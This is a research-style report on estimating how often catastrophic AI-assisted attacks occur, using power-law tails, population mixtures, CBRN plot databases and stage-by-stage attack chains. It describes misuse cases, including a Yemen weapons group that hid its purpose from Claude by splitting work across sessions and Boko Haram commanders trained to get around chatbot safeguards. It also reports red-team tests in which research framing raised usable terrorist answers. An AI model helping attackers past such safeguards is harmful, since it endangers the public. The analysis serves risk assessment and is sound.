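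| Deaths, at least | Attacks a year, a = 1.2 | Attacks a year, a = 1.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.0063 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.00016 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 | 100 |

If two power-law tails start at the same threshold, the ratio between their estimates of how often a larger attack occurs is the attack's size, as a multiple of the threshold, raised to the power of the difference between their exponents. A million deaths is 100,000 times a threshold of 10 deaths, so exponents that differ by 0.4 give estimates that differ by a factor of 100,000^0.4 = 100. The two exponents may be almost indistinguishable in data on attacks that kill fewer than 100 people, yet one implies an attack that kills a million people every 100,000 years and the other every 10 million years.

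More data would narrow the range. The standard error of the exponent a is about a divided by the square root of the number of events above the threshold. If a is 1.4, about 200 events give a 95% range of 1.2 to 1.6. The top of the 95% range for million-death attacks is about seven times the bottom with 994 events, and more than a million times the bottom with 20. These figures assume that the power law is correct at every size, so they leave out the disagreement between models that dominated the debate over 9/11.

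The recorded frequencies of historical catastrophes don't follow a single power law. Since 1500, wars, famines, epidemics and similar disasters that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade have occurred about 0.02 times a year. Those that killed at least 10% were about a tenth as common, which implies a power law with an exponent of 1. That power law predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1%, but historical records contain only about 0.08. Smaller catastrophes may be rarer than the power law predicts, or historians may have missed many of them.

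An analyst who saw only the smaller catastrophes would make the opposite error. A line through the rates of disasters that kill at least 0.1% and at least 1% of humanity has an exponent of 0.6. Extending it to 10% gives a rate of 0.005 a year, 2.5 times the rate based on the large events.

### Cyberattacks and data breaches

Cyberattack losses provide more data than terrorism does, and most fits find a very heavy tail. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), the average loss from 719 malicious data breaches was 47 times the median, and estimates for some types of cyber event were consistent with an infinite mean.

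Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used small events to estimate the frequency of large ones. They had a language model search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for incidents that hit several organisations at once. The search found four known catastrophes and more than 150 incidents that cost less than $1 billion each, which they call cyber kittens. They manually checked 300 claims that the model had linked to shared events and found that it had mislabelled four.

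Insurance payouts are a poor measure of total losses because policies have deductibles and limits. Henderson and colleagues therefore ranked events by number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. All four catastrophes were among the ten largest events by this measure. Events ten times as large were five to seven times as rare, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.70 to 0.85. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in the data would happen about once every 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion.

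They describe such a loss as catastrophic but not extraordinary for insurers. However, an exponent below 1 means that even larger events contribute more to the expected loss. Extrapolating by another factor of ten gives an event about every 1,000 to 1,400 years, costing $1 trillion to $2.5 trillion if losses grow in proportion to the number of victims. The estimate also extrapolates from five years of claims to two centuries, and it assumes that so many organisations could share a weakness. In the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, for example, a faulty update could disrupt only computers that ran the company's software.

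Data breaches have a similar limit, because thieves cannot steal more records than a database holds. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) cites an earlier estimate of about 0.7 for the tail exponent but finds that breach sizes have a finite maximum. That maximum can rise as companies build larger databases, so an analyst should estimate it from the size of current databases rather than the largest past breach.

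*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) tested a forecast of stolen records against the actual total. The study analysed 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records each. One in ten exceeded a million records, which implies an exponent of about 0.5 between those two sizes. The study predicted that hackers would most likely take about 0.5 billion records in the second half of 2018, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The actual total was close to 0.5 billion. This supports the central estimate, but a single half-year can't show whether the 5% probability was right.

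### Physical limits and separate mechanisms

A fitted power law can assign probability to events too large to be physically possible. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) point out in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* that if Americans' heights had their present average but followed a power law, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, and the limit for a particular weapon may be much lower. Schoenberg suggests a tapered distribution, which follows a power law up to a point and then falls off exponentially. The taper makes huge events less likely without ruling them out, but its position is hard to estimate when few observed events are near it.

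The opposite error is to miss a mechanism that produces events larger than the curve predicts. Reich and Porter compare terrorism with rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms cause most heavy rain but tropical storms cause the most extreme rain. One can learn little about tropical storms from data on thunderstorms. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch argue that large terrorist attacks don't need a separate explanation, because one distribution fits attacks of all sizes. But a good fit to past attacks cannot rule out a mechanism that has not yet operated.

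Biological weapons are the clearest example because a contagious pathogen can spread to people far from the attack, while a bomb kills only those near it. Clauset and Woodard put the chance of a 9/11-sized chemical or biological attack between 1968 and 2007 at 2.3%, with a 90% range from 0% to 8.5%. That estimate is based on the few, mostly small chemical and biological attacks in the database, so it contains almost no information about an epidemic. A related problem is whether one curve should be fitted to attacks by different kinds of attacker.

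*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system that causes no harm until some variable crosses a threshold, after which the harm jumps. If AI risk worked this way, records from below the threshold would contain no information about the size of the jump. The paper does not establish that the resulting tail is heavy, because its proof assumes that harm grows without limit near the threshold, but in its main example harm is smallest there.

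### What AI harm data allow

Fraud is the most promising case for a tail fit, but the tail exponent can't be estimated from the total loss the FBI has published. If the FBI also published the individual losses behind its 22,364 complaints about AI-related fraud, the top 5% would give about 1,100 events. That would be enough to estimate the exponent to within about 6% and to extrapolate to losses perhaps ten times the largest recorded.

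The severity scores in the MIT tracker are too coarse for fitting a tail, but they can show how unevenly harm is distributed. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) applied Gini indices, best known as measures of income inequality, to MIT's incident data. They found the strongest concentration in environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. These results help identify the types of harm in which a few incidents matter most, but they do not give a frequency for incidents worse than those in the data.

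A rising record loss is also weak evidence that the tail is getting heavier, because the largest of many losses is usually larger than the largest of a few. With an exponent of 1.4, ten times as many incidents would make the typical record about five times as large, even if the distribution stayed the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit in which a Minnesota solar company blamed Google's AI search for losing it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. An analyst has to compare the whole distribution of losses in each period, not just these two cases.

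There are too few deadly AI-enabled attacks to fit any curve to their death tolls. Expert judgement cannot easily replace the missing data, because people find it hard to estimate extreme tails by intuition, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes. An analyst could start from the curve for all terrorist attacks, but would need separate evidence of how much AI changes the number of attacks or their severity.

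### Forecasting rare outputs from language models

Harmful answers from a language model are much easier to study, because researchers can generate as many as they need. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

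Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe and sampled from the altered version. They then gave each answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 2,000 times as likely to write a particular harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/2,000. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

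They used these estimates to forecast the worst case among new requests. If F is the share of requests whose chance of a harmful answer is at or below some level, then the probability that at least one of n new requests exceeds that level is

1 − F^n

For example, if one request in 1,000 has more than a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, a batch of 1,000 new requests has a 63% chance of including at least one such request.

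Angell and colleagues tested this on 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests. The forecast they made from a random 30% agreed well with the other 70%. Nobody can run the same test on catastrophes, because there is no second set of them to compare with the forecast.

The test was easier than forecasting for real users. Each request had 25 rewordings and the split was random, so most requests would have had versions in both sets. The second set was also only slightly more than twice the size of the first, whereas a popular chatbot receives billions of messages. Real users may also ask questions unlike any in the test. Finally, the method requires access to the model's weights.

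This kind of forecast also covers only what the model writes, as judged by another AI model. It could supply one factor in a precursor analysis, the chance that a request gets past the safeguards. The analyst would still have to estimate how many attackers make such requests and what they can do with the answers.

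## Whether fraudsters and mass-casualty attackers belong to one distribution

A tail fitted to crime data applies only to people like those who committed the crimes. An analyst can therefore extrapolate from AI-assisted fraud to mass murder only if fraudsters and mass-casualty attackers have similar enough aims and abilities for a single distribution to describe the harm they do.

### The case for two populations

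Fraudsters want crimes they can repeat, so they have to stay alive and out of prison. Killing people would draw a much larger police investigation without earning them more money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible needs to succeed only once and may expect to die in the attempt.

Criminals sometimes seem to hold back when their crimes could kill. In May 2021 the Conti ransomware gang disabled computers across Ireland's public health service, then handed over the decryption tool for free within a week, though it still threatened to publish patients' data. The gang may have wanted money but not deaths, but outsiders can only guess at its reasons.

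The two populations can also grow separately. Cheap voice cloning may draw thousands of people into fraud without making anyone want to poison a city. A curve that covers both kinds of event is therefore a sum of two components. If F frauds and A attacks a year exceed some threshold, with tail exponents f and k, the number of events a year that are at least r times the threshold is

F × r^(−f) + A × r^(−k)

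Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 frauds and ten attacks in one year each do at least $10 million of harm, with deaths converted to money. The frauds have a tail exponent of 1.5 and the attacks 0.5. The next year there are 5,000 frauds and still ten attacks. An analyst who does not separate the two groups fits one power law to all the incidents.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
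| Frauds of at least $10 million | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Attacks of at least $10 million | 10 | 10 |
| Exponent fitted to the pooled list | 1.47 | 1.49 |
| Events a year of at least $100 billion, pooled fit | 0.0013 | 0.0053 |
| Events a year of at least $100 billion, two components | 0.101 | 0.105 |

(The average of ln(size / threshold) is 1 divided by the exponent in each component, so the pooled exponent in the first year is 1,010 / (1,000/1.5 + 10/0.5) = 1.47.)

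Four thousand extra frauds quadruple the pooled estimate of how often $100 billion events occur. The true frequency rises by only 4%, because attacks cause nearly all events of that size and the number of attacks has not changed. The pooled estimate is also too low, by a factor of about 76 in the first year and 20 in the second, because ten attacks hardly affect an exponent fitted to more than 1,000 events.

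Raising the threshold helps but leaves little data. In the first year, attacks are as common as frauds among events above $1 billion, and there are two such events a year. In the second year, the threshold must be $5 billion for attacks to be as common as frauds, and fewer than one event a year exceeds it.

Pooling can also make attacks look more severe than they are. Published exponents are around 0.65 for detected frauds in firms and 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks. If AI-assisted crimes followed those figures, including frauds would give the pooled curve a heavier tail than attacks have on their own.

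### Plots involving unconventional weapons

The best evidence on mass-casualty attackers comes from databases of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots by non-state actors. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) surveys the illicit use of biological agents since 1900. A 2001 revision extends the survey through 2000 and confirms 180 cases involving non-state actors.

| Stage reached | Terrorist | Criminal | Other or uncertain |
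|---|---|---|---|
| Used an agent or tried to | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| Acquired an agent | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Showed interest | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Made a threat or staged a hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 |

About three-quarters of the cases were threats or hoaxes. The 21 cases of use or attempted use killed ten people, and criminals were responsible for all ten deaths.

Terrorists and criminals differ sharply in their aims. Carus lists mass murder as an aim in four terrorist cases and no criminal ones, and extortion in 13 criminal cases and no terrorist ones. Part of this difference arises because Carus separates terrorists from criminals by motive. But a criminal could want mass murder out of revenge, and none of the criminals in the 56 confirmed cases had that aim.

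A larger database comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. It covers attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots" with an ideological motive (START, *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*). Its successor, described in *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), has 593 events up to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and only 28 of those involved a biological agent. In 65 of the attacks, the chemical, biological or radiological material is known to have killed people, 546 in all.

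Counts like these depend on the source. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, which used a different database, found 390 attacks and 930 deaths from 1970 to 2018. The gap may be partly because Binder counts only deaths that the agents themselves caused.

The share of plots that reach an attack also varies with the motive. In START's data, 2 of 22 right-wing plots reached an attack, compared with 70 of 199 Islamist plots and all 22 anti-abortion plots. The anti-abortion figure is probably so high because abandoned plots never entered the database.

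A few organisations carried out many of the recorded attacks. Binder traces the three main surges to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place in or near an active insurgency. An analyst who treated the attacks as independent would therefore overestimate how much evidence they provide about the next group.

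START also keeps a database of 541 individuals, in which 12 people acting alone killed five or more victims each, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, which shows that ideology is the wrong way to separate mass-casualty attackers from other criminals. "Criminal" here includes poisoners and angry employees as well as people seeking money, so these cases do not show that fraud leads to mass murder.

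### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest example of a group that wanted mass deaths and had the resources to pursue them. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the group had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and millions of dollars for weapons. Much of what is known about its weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with the group's former leaders.

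Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without harming anyone. Its chemical weapons worked better. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* reports that sarin, a nerve agent, killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and that the subway attack sent more than 5,000 people to hospital. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interviews, said a trained chemist can follow a recipe but growing bacteria takes hands-on experience (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)).

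An analyst who sorted events by death toll would wrongly group Aum's Tokyo attack with many ordinary shootings and bombings, because its aim places it with the attacks that could have killed thousands.

Aum also shows that people can move from one population to another. In 1988 its leaders concealed an accidental death, and in 1989 they ordered the murders of a member who wanted to leave and a lawyer who opposed them. They turned to mass attacks in 1990. That autumn, police arrested three leaders for fraud in buying land but did not know that the group was building a chemical weapons plant on it.

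That arrest put a future mass-casualty attacker into the fraud statistics. The useful information was who had bought the land and why, since neither the size of the fraud nor a curve fitted to land frauds would have shown the danger. Bleek concludes that failed attacks can be a warning of later, more successful ones, which is a reason to follow up individual cases instead of counting them.

### The case for one distribution

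The strongest statistical evidence against splitting the data comes from research on terrorism. Clauset and colleagues fitted power laws to 10,878 attacks that killed or injured someone between 1968 and 2006. One power law described the pooled data well, even though the attacks involved different weapons, countries and groups.

| Attacks | Number | Tail exponent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
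| All | 10,878 | 1.48 | 0.07 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 1.52 | 0.07 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 1.37 | 0.05 |
| Knives | 254 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Fire | 133 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| In OECD countries | 1,244 | 1.02 | 0.09 |
| Elsewhere | 9,634 | 1.51 | 0.07 |

Clauset and Woodard call this regularity puzzling because each attack depends so much on circumstances. They think it suggests that data on small attacks can help researchers estimate how often large ones occur.

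Shared tools are another argument for pooling. Anthropic reports that a method it first documented in a suspected state-sponsored hacking campaign in November 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Its investigators can no longer tell who is behind an operation from how sophisticated it is. The cases investigated were the company's most notable, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary misuse.

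Some criminals also acquire the means to do physical harm. In one of Anthropic's cases, extortionists who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the current in car chargers in customers' homes. Binder describes a criminal group that released an irritant chemical in Hawaiian nightclubs between 2015 and 2017, and notes that such offenders often care little about public safety.

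These arguments support pooling some data, but not combining fraud with mass murder. Everyone in the terrorism database had already chosen political violence, so a regular pattern among them is weak evidence about people who chose fraud. Shared tools make attackers' abilities more alike, but their aims still differ, since an extortionist needs a victim who is alive and able to pay. For attacks on hospitals, it may be reasonable to pool criminals and terrorists when estimating how often intruders get into the network, but to separate them when estimating how often an intruder would try to kill patients.

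### Why a mixture can look like a single power law

A good fit to pooled data does not show that there is only one population. In the invented first year, the share of events above any given size differs by at most about 0.4 percentage points between the true mixture and the single fitted power law. With 1,010 events, the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would reject the single power law only if the gap were about 3 points or more. Detecting a gap of 0.4 points would take nearly 80,000 events.

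In the terrorism data, chemical and biological attacks have a much heavier tail than other attacks, but they barely affect the pooled fit because they are only 19 of the 10,878 attacks.

Several groups can even produce a power law together that none of them follows individually. Suppose that 1,000 attackers a year each kill about one person, 100 each kill about ten, ten each kill about 100, and one kills about 1,000. Their combined attacks roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 1, although no group produces attacks of another group's size. Extrapolating that power law predicts an attack with 10,000 deaths every ten years. Such an attack would require a fifth group, and data on the first four don't show whether one exists.

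### What AI changes

AI could make more people able to carry out a mass-casualty attack, make more people want to, or do neither while fraud multiplies. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that ability has limited such attacks more than motivation has. If so, AI that supplies expertise could greatly increase the risk even if the number of would-be killers stays the same. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects no overnight transformation but sees AI lowering the barriers to planning, propaganda and recruitment. Easier propaganda and recruitment could increase the number of willing attackers.

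The most detailed recent evidence concerns people who were already willing to carry out attacks. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. Both of the group's factions have set up AI units, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, and Islamic State has trained Boko Haram commanders to get around chatbots' safeguards. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) describes AI as part of the group's combat and daily operations. This is good evidence that the group uses AI, but interviews cannot show how many attacks would have failed without it.

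Lone plotters also use chatbots. ICCT reports that in late August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the planning. Such cases could mean that AI attracts new attackers, or only that plotters who would have searched the web now ask a chatbot.

Other research measures how often chatbots give usable answers to terrorist requests. Tech Against Terrorism, a monitoring organisation, sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses to 27 models. DW reports that 32% of the answers were usable, rising to 42% when the request claimed to be for research. Tech Against Terrorism calls this a minimum because it asked single questions, only in English, and covered 26 of its 151 types of use. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports later results in which three in five models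 failed the organisation's safety test. These tests show how easily a terrorist could get an answer, but not how many terrorists ask or whether the answers help them.

START's data show no rise in unconventional plots in the first year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Ideological events have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Internet fraud grew enormously after 2017, so the two kinds of crime did not rise together. But the data stop in June 2024, before the most capable models existed, and some plots become public only years later.

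AI could make more people willing to attempt an attack, or it could make plotters more likely to reach an attempt. An analyst can look for signs of each effect in the number of plots and how far they get. Suppose the authorities learn of 50 plots a year and 10 of them reach an attempted attack. If AI doubled the number of willing people, there would be about 100 plots and 20 attempts. If it doubled plotters' chance of reaching an attempt, there would still be 50 plots but 20 attempts. Better policing could hide either change, and plotters who became better at avoiding detection would also raise the share of plots that reach an attempt.

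### Deciding whether to split the data

An analyst should define the groups before looking at the harm, because putting every attack with more than 100 deaths into its own group guarantees that the groups will have different tails. Three features are more useful than the death toll for defining the groups.

| Feature | Question to answer | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What harm did the person want? | Money; the death of a chosen victim; many deaths |
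| Capability | What could the person do without AI? | No training; relevant training; a funded team |
| Target | What did the person try to reach? | Bank accounts; a hospital network; a crowd |

Grouping attackers by weapon type is a poor substitute for grouping them by aim, because it would put the same people in two populations. Binder found that at least 12 of 32 abandoned plots to use unconventional weapons led to a plot with conventional ones. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney planned a chemical attack, switched to a bomb on an aircraft, and then returned to the chemical plan.

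Using all three features creates 27 groups, which is too many for most data. START's new database of criminal cases has 71 events, an average of fewer than three per group. It is better to begin with aim and add another feature only if the data support it. Many cases will lack the necessary information. Carus could not establish the aim in 88 of 180 cases, and START's data lack the education level of 393 of 541 individuals. The analyst can keep the unknown cases separate, then check how the results change if all of them are assigned to one group or the other.

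One way to test whether two groups need separate curves is to compare their tail exponents. The difference should be at least about twice its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors. In the terrorism data, explosives and firearms differ by 0.15 with a standard error of 0.09, which is too little to justify separate curves. OECD and non-OECD countries differ by 0.49 with a standard error of 0.11, and chemical and biological attacks differ from explosives by about 1.0 with a standard error of 0.21. Both differences meet the threshold. Clauset and colleagues warn that the recorded casualties for the Tokyo attack are too high, but leaving it out would raise the exponent for chemical and biological attacks only from 0.5 to about 0.6.

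A likelihood-ratio test asks whether two exponents explain the labelled events sufficiently better than one. For groups of n₁ and n₂ events with exponents a₁ and a₂, and a pooled exponent a, the test statistic is

2 × [n₁ ln a₁ + n₂ ln a₂ − (n₁ + n₂) ln a]

A test statistic above 3.84 supports the split at the usual 5% level. For the invented 1,000 frauds and ten attacks, it is 17.6, so labels can reveal a difference that is invisible in the pooled curve. If the attacks had an exponent of 1.0 instead of 0.5, the statistic would be only 1.9. Ten attacks would then be too few to justify a split, but that would not be evidence that the populations are the same.

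The analyst can also check whether the two rates move together. If frauds rise fivefold from one year to the next and attacks belong to the same population, attacks should rise about fivefold too. If there were instead ten attacks in each year, the probability of a result at least that far below a fivefold rise would be about 0.06%. With only two attacks in each year, it would be 13%, and the test would be inconclusive. A change in the share of frauds or attacks that gets recorded could also make frauds appear to rise while attacks stay flat.

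Trying many ways to split the data creates false discoveries. If 20 features are unrelated to severity, on average one of them will still pass a test at the 5% level. The analyst should therefore choose the split in advance or check it on data from later years.

### When the dangerous group has only a few cases

If fraudsters and mass-casualty attackers clearly have different aims, an analyst should keep the two groups separate, even when there are too few attackers for any statistical test. Adding thousands of frauds would make the estimate look more precise without adding evidence about the attackers.

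Carus's four cases with mass murder as an aim, spread over about a century, give a rough rate of 0.04 a year, with a 95% range from 0.011 to 0.10. But Carus names only two groups that clearly wanted to kill large numbers of people. Counting only those two groups halves the rate to 0.02 a year, with a range from 0.0024 to 0.072. Both ranges depend on the rate being constant and on records from 1910 being as complete as those from 1990, which is unlikely. They also describe how often such groups appeared, not how often they succeeded.

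The unit of analysis should be the group or plot, since Aum's many attacks are little evidence of how often another such group will form. With four cases, the standard error of a tail exponent is half the exponent, so fitting a severity curve is pointless. Analysts have to estimate severity from what a particular weapon could do and the barriers that remain. They should also recalculate the rate after adding or removing each doubtful case. If one case changes the rate more than a year of new fraud data would, the next step is to investigate that case.

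## From an observed attempt to the chance of catastrophe

Once investigators know how far an attempt got, an analyst can ask what else would have had to happen for it to kill many people. The analyst lists the stages between an idea and a catastrophe, then estimates the chance of completing each remaining stage. Nuclear analysts use the same calculation for equipment failures, such as failing pumps.

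### The stages of an attack

Six broad stages fit most deliberate attacks.

| Stage | The attacker has completed it after |
|---|---|
| Intent | deciding to cause mass harm |
| Planning | choosing a method and a target |
| Acquisition | obtaining the materials, equipment or access |
| Production | making a weapon or tool that works |
| Delivery | using it against the target |
| Harm | killing or injuring people on the scale being estimated |

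In a cyberattack, acquisition might mean stealing passwords and production might mean writing malicious software.

We classify an attempt by the last stage the plotters completed. If police arrest plotters who have chemicals but no working device, the plotters have completed acquisition. Suppose their chances of succeeding at production, delivery and harm would have been 20%, 30% and 10%, each assuming success at the stage before. The probability of catastrophe given acquisition is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006.

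To get a yearly frequency, the analyst should choose one stage in advance and count every attempt that got at least that far. A plot that reached production also passed through planning, so adding separate estimates for the two stages would count it twice.

Historical records can supply some of the chances. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by non-state groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 attempts (21%, with a 95% range of about 12% to 34%). These rates are probably too high, because failed attempts are less likely to become known. Far fewer cases reached the later stages, so estimates for those stages depend more on judgement.

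### The weapons group in Yemen

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for weapons. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a set of missile designs, including a hypersonic one. It ran several copies of Claude at once, using one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed it.

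The group test-fired the guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours members were asking Claude why it had. The group had therefore completed planning and acquisition for the rocket and was partway through production. Anthropic reports no test of the missiles, so they belong at an earlier stage. The group still had to fix the rocket, build more and use them against people. Even then, one guided rocket would be unlikely to kill 1,000 people, so the chance at the harm stage is much lower for the rocket than it might be for a long-range missile.

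Anthropic says it had limited visibility into the overall programme. A company that sees only the software work can't tell how many rockets a group has, how good the other components are, or who would decide to fire them. The failed test is weak evidence about the chance of a later success, because a single failure rules out only success rates above 95% at the usual level of confidence.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude. The ban therefore removed a source of help without ending the attempt. Unlike a reactor accident, which can't resume once the reactor is repaired, a weapons project can continue from where it stopped.

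An analyst can't use this case to estimate how many such attempts occur each year, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report. The case is also weak evidence of how much risk AI added, because the group already had hardware and expertise and used Claude in place of human software engineers. To estimate the added risk, an analyst would need to know whether the group could have hired engineers instead, and how much longer the work would have taken without Claude.

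### A worked chain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups a year complete a serious plan for a mass-casualty attack. Each group must then complete acquisition, production and delivery, with a 10% chance of success at each step. A delivered weapon has a 20% chance of killing at least 1,000 people.

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0004 attacks a year

That is one attack every 2,500 years. If the chance at each of the three 10% stages could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the result ranges from 0.00005 to 0.0032 attacks a year, or from one attack in 20,000 years to one in about 300. The top of this range is 64 times the bottom, even though each stage's estimate is off by at most a factor of two.

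The extremes require all three errors to be in the same direction. If 5% to 20% is a 90% range for each stage and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the result narrows to about 0.00012 to 0.0013. But an analyst who overrates attackers' skill will probably do so at every stage, so the wider range is more realistic.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, where data are scarce. An engineer assessing a power grid can combine the known failure rates of its generators and transformers, but a modern AI system does not divide into parts with separate failure rates, and its behaviour can change with each update. Bands suit the final result better than the individual stages, because multiplying ranges widens them. If three stages each have a chance between 1% and 10%, their product is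 between one in a million and one in a thousand.

### Dependence, repeated tries and learning

The worked chain assumes that all groups are alike and that each gets one try at each stage. The table changes these assumptions but keeps the average chance of success on a first try at 10%.

| Assumption | Chance of completing all three stages | Attacks a year with at least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
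| All groups alike, one try per stage | 0.1% | 0.0004 |
| One group in ten is highly skilled | 1.7% | 0.0067 |
| All groups alike, three tries per stage | 2.0% | 0.0080 |
| Three tries, with the chance doubling after each failure | 18% | 0.073 |

In the second row, a skilled group has a 55% chance at each stage and any other group has 5%. The average across all groups is 10%. Skilled groups account for nearly all the attempts that complete every stage, so the rate is 17 times as high as in the basic chain. Multiplication still gives the right answer if each chance applies only to groups that completed the earlier stages. These chances rise from 10% to 33% to 52% because skilled groups make up a larger share of the remaining groups at each stage. An analyst who estimates all three chances for a typical group will get a rate that is far too low.

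Repeated tries matter most when a failure does not undo earlier progress. A group with three tries at each stage has a 27% chance of completing any given stage (1 − 0.9³), which raises the overall rate about 20-fold. If every failure sent the group back to the beginning, three full attempts would only triple the rate. The Yemen group did not have to start again after its failed test.

The number of tries is limited because some attackers give up and police catch others. Righetti estimates that of people who put a month's work into making a virus as a weapon, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. If each try has a 10% chance of success and a 20% chance of arrest, even a group that never gives up completes the stage only a third of the time.

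In the last row, groups learn from their failures, so the chance rises from 10% to 20% and then to 40%. The rate becomes 0.073 a year, or about one attack every 14 years. Learning this fast at every stage is an extreme assumption, but it shows why an analyst should record what attackers did after a failure. AI that diagnoses a failed test within hours could raise the chance of success on the next try and let a group fit in more tries before it runs out of money or patience.

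### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The research organisation SaferAI has built chains like this for cybercrime. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending deceptive emails to state hackers stealing secrets. In each scenario,

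yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The baseline describes attackers who get no meaningful help from AI. SaferAI's researchers drew it from police and government figures, security companies' reports and case studies, most of which date from before criminals used AI widely. They split the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of 14 attacker objectives, such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. An attack succeeds only if it completes every step in its scenario.

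To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked how each number would change if attackers had a model able to solve a particular task from one of two benchmarks. Cybench contains hacking competition problems, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. Each had to provide about 50 estimates per round, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

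A Bayesian network combines the experts' answers. It links quantities so that the probability distribution of each depends on the quantities feeding into it. Here, the benchmark score affects the number of attackers, their chance of success at each step and the damage. A computer draws values from these distributions thousands of times to get a range for yearly damage. Each draw uses values from only one expert, so a pessimist's high estimates are used together.

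With the best AI available in late 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall is an artefact of the ranges they gave. These were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average.

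No single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios. In the scenario both groups assessed, the human experts predicted a much larger rise than the simulated experts, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. The risk estimates for the eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore be too low. The study advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

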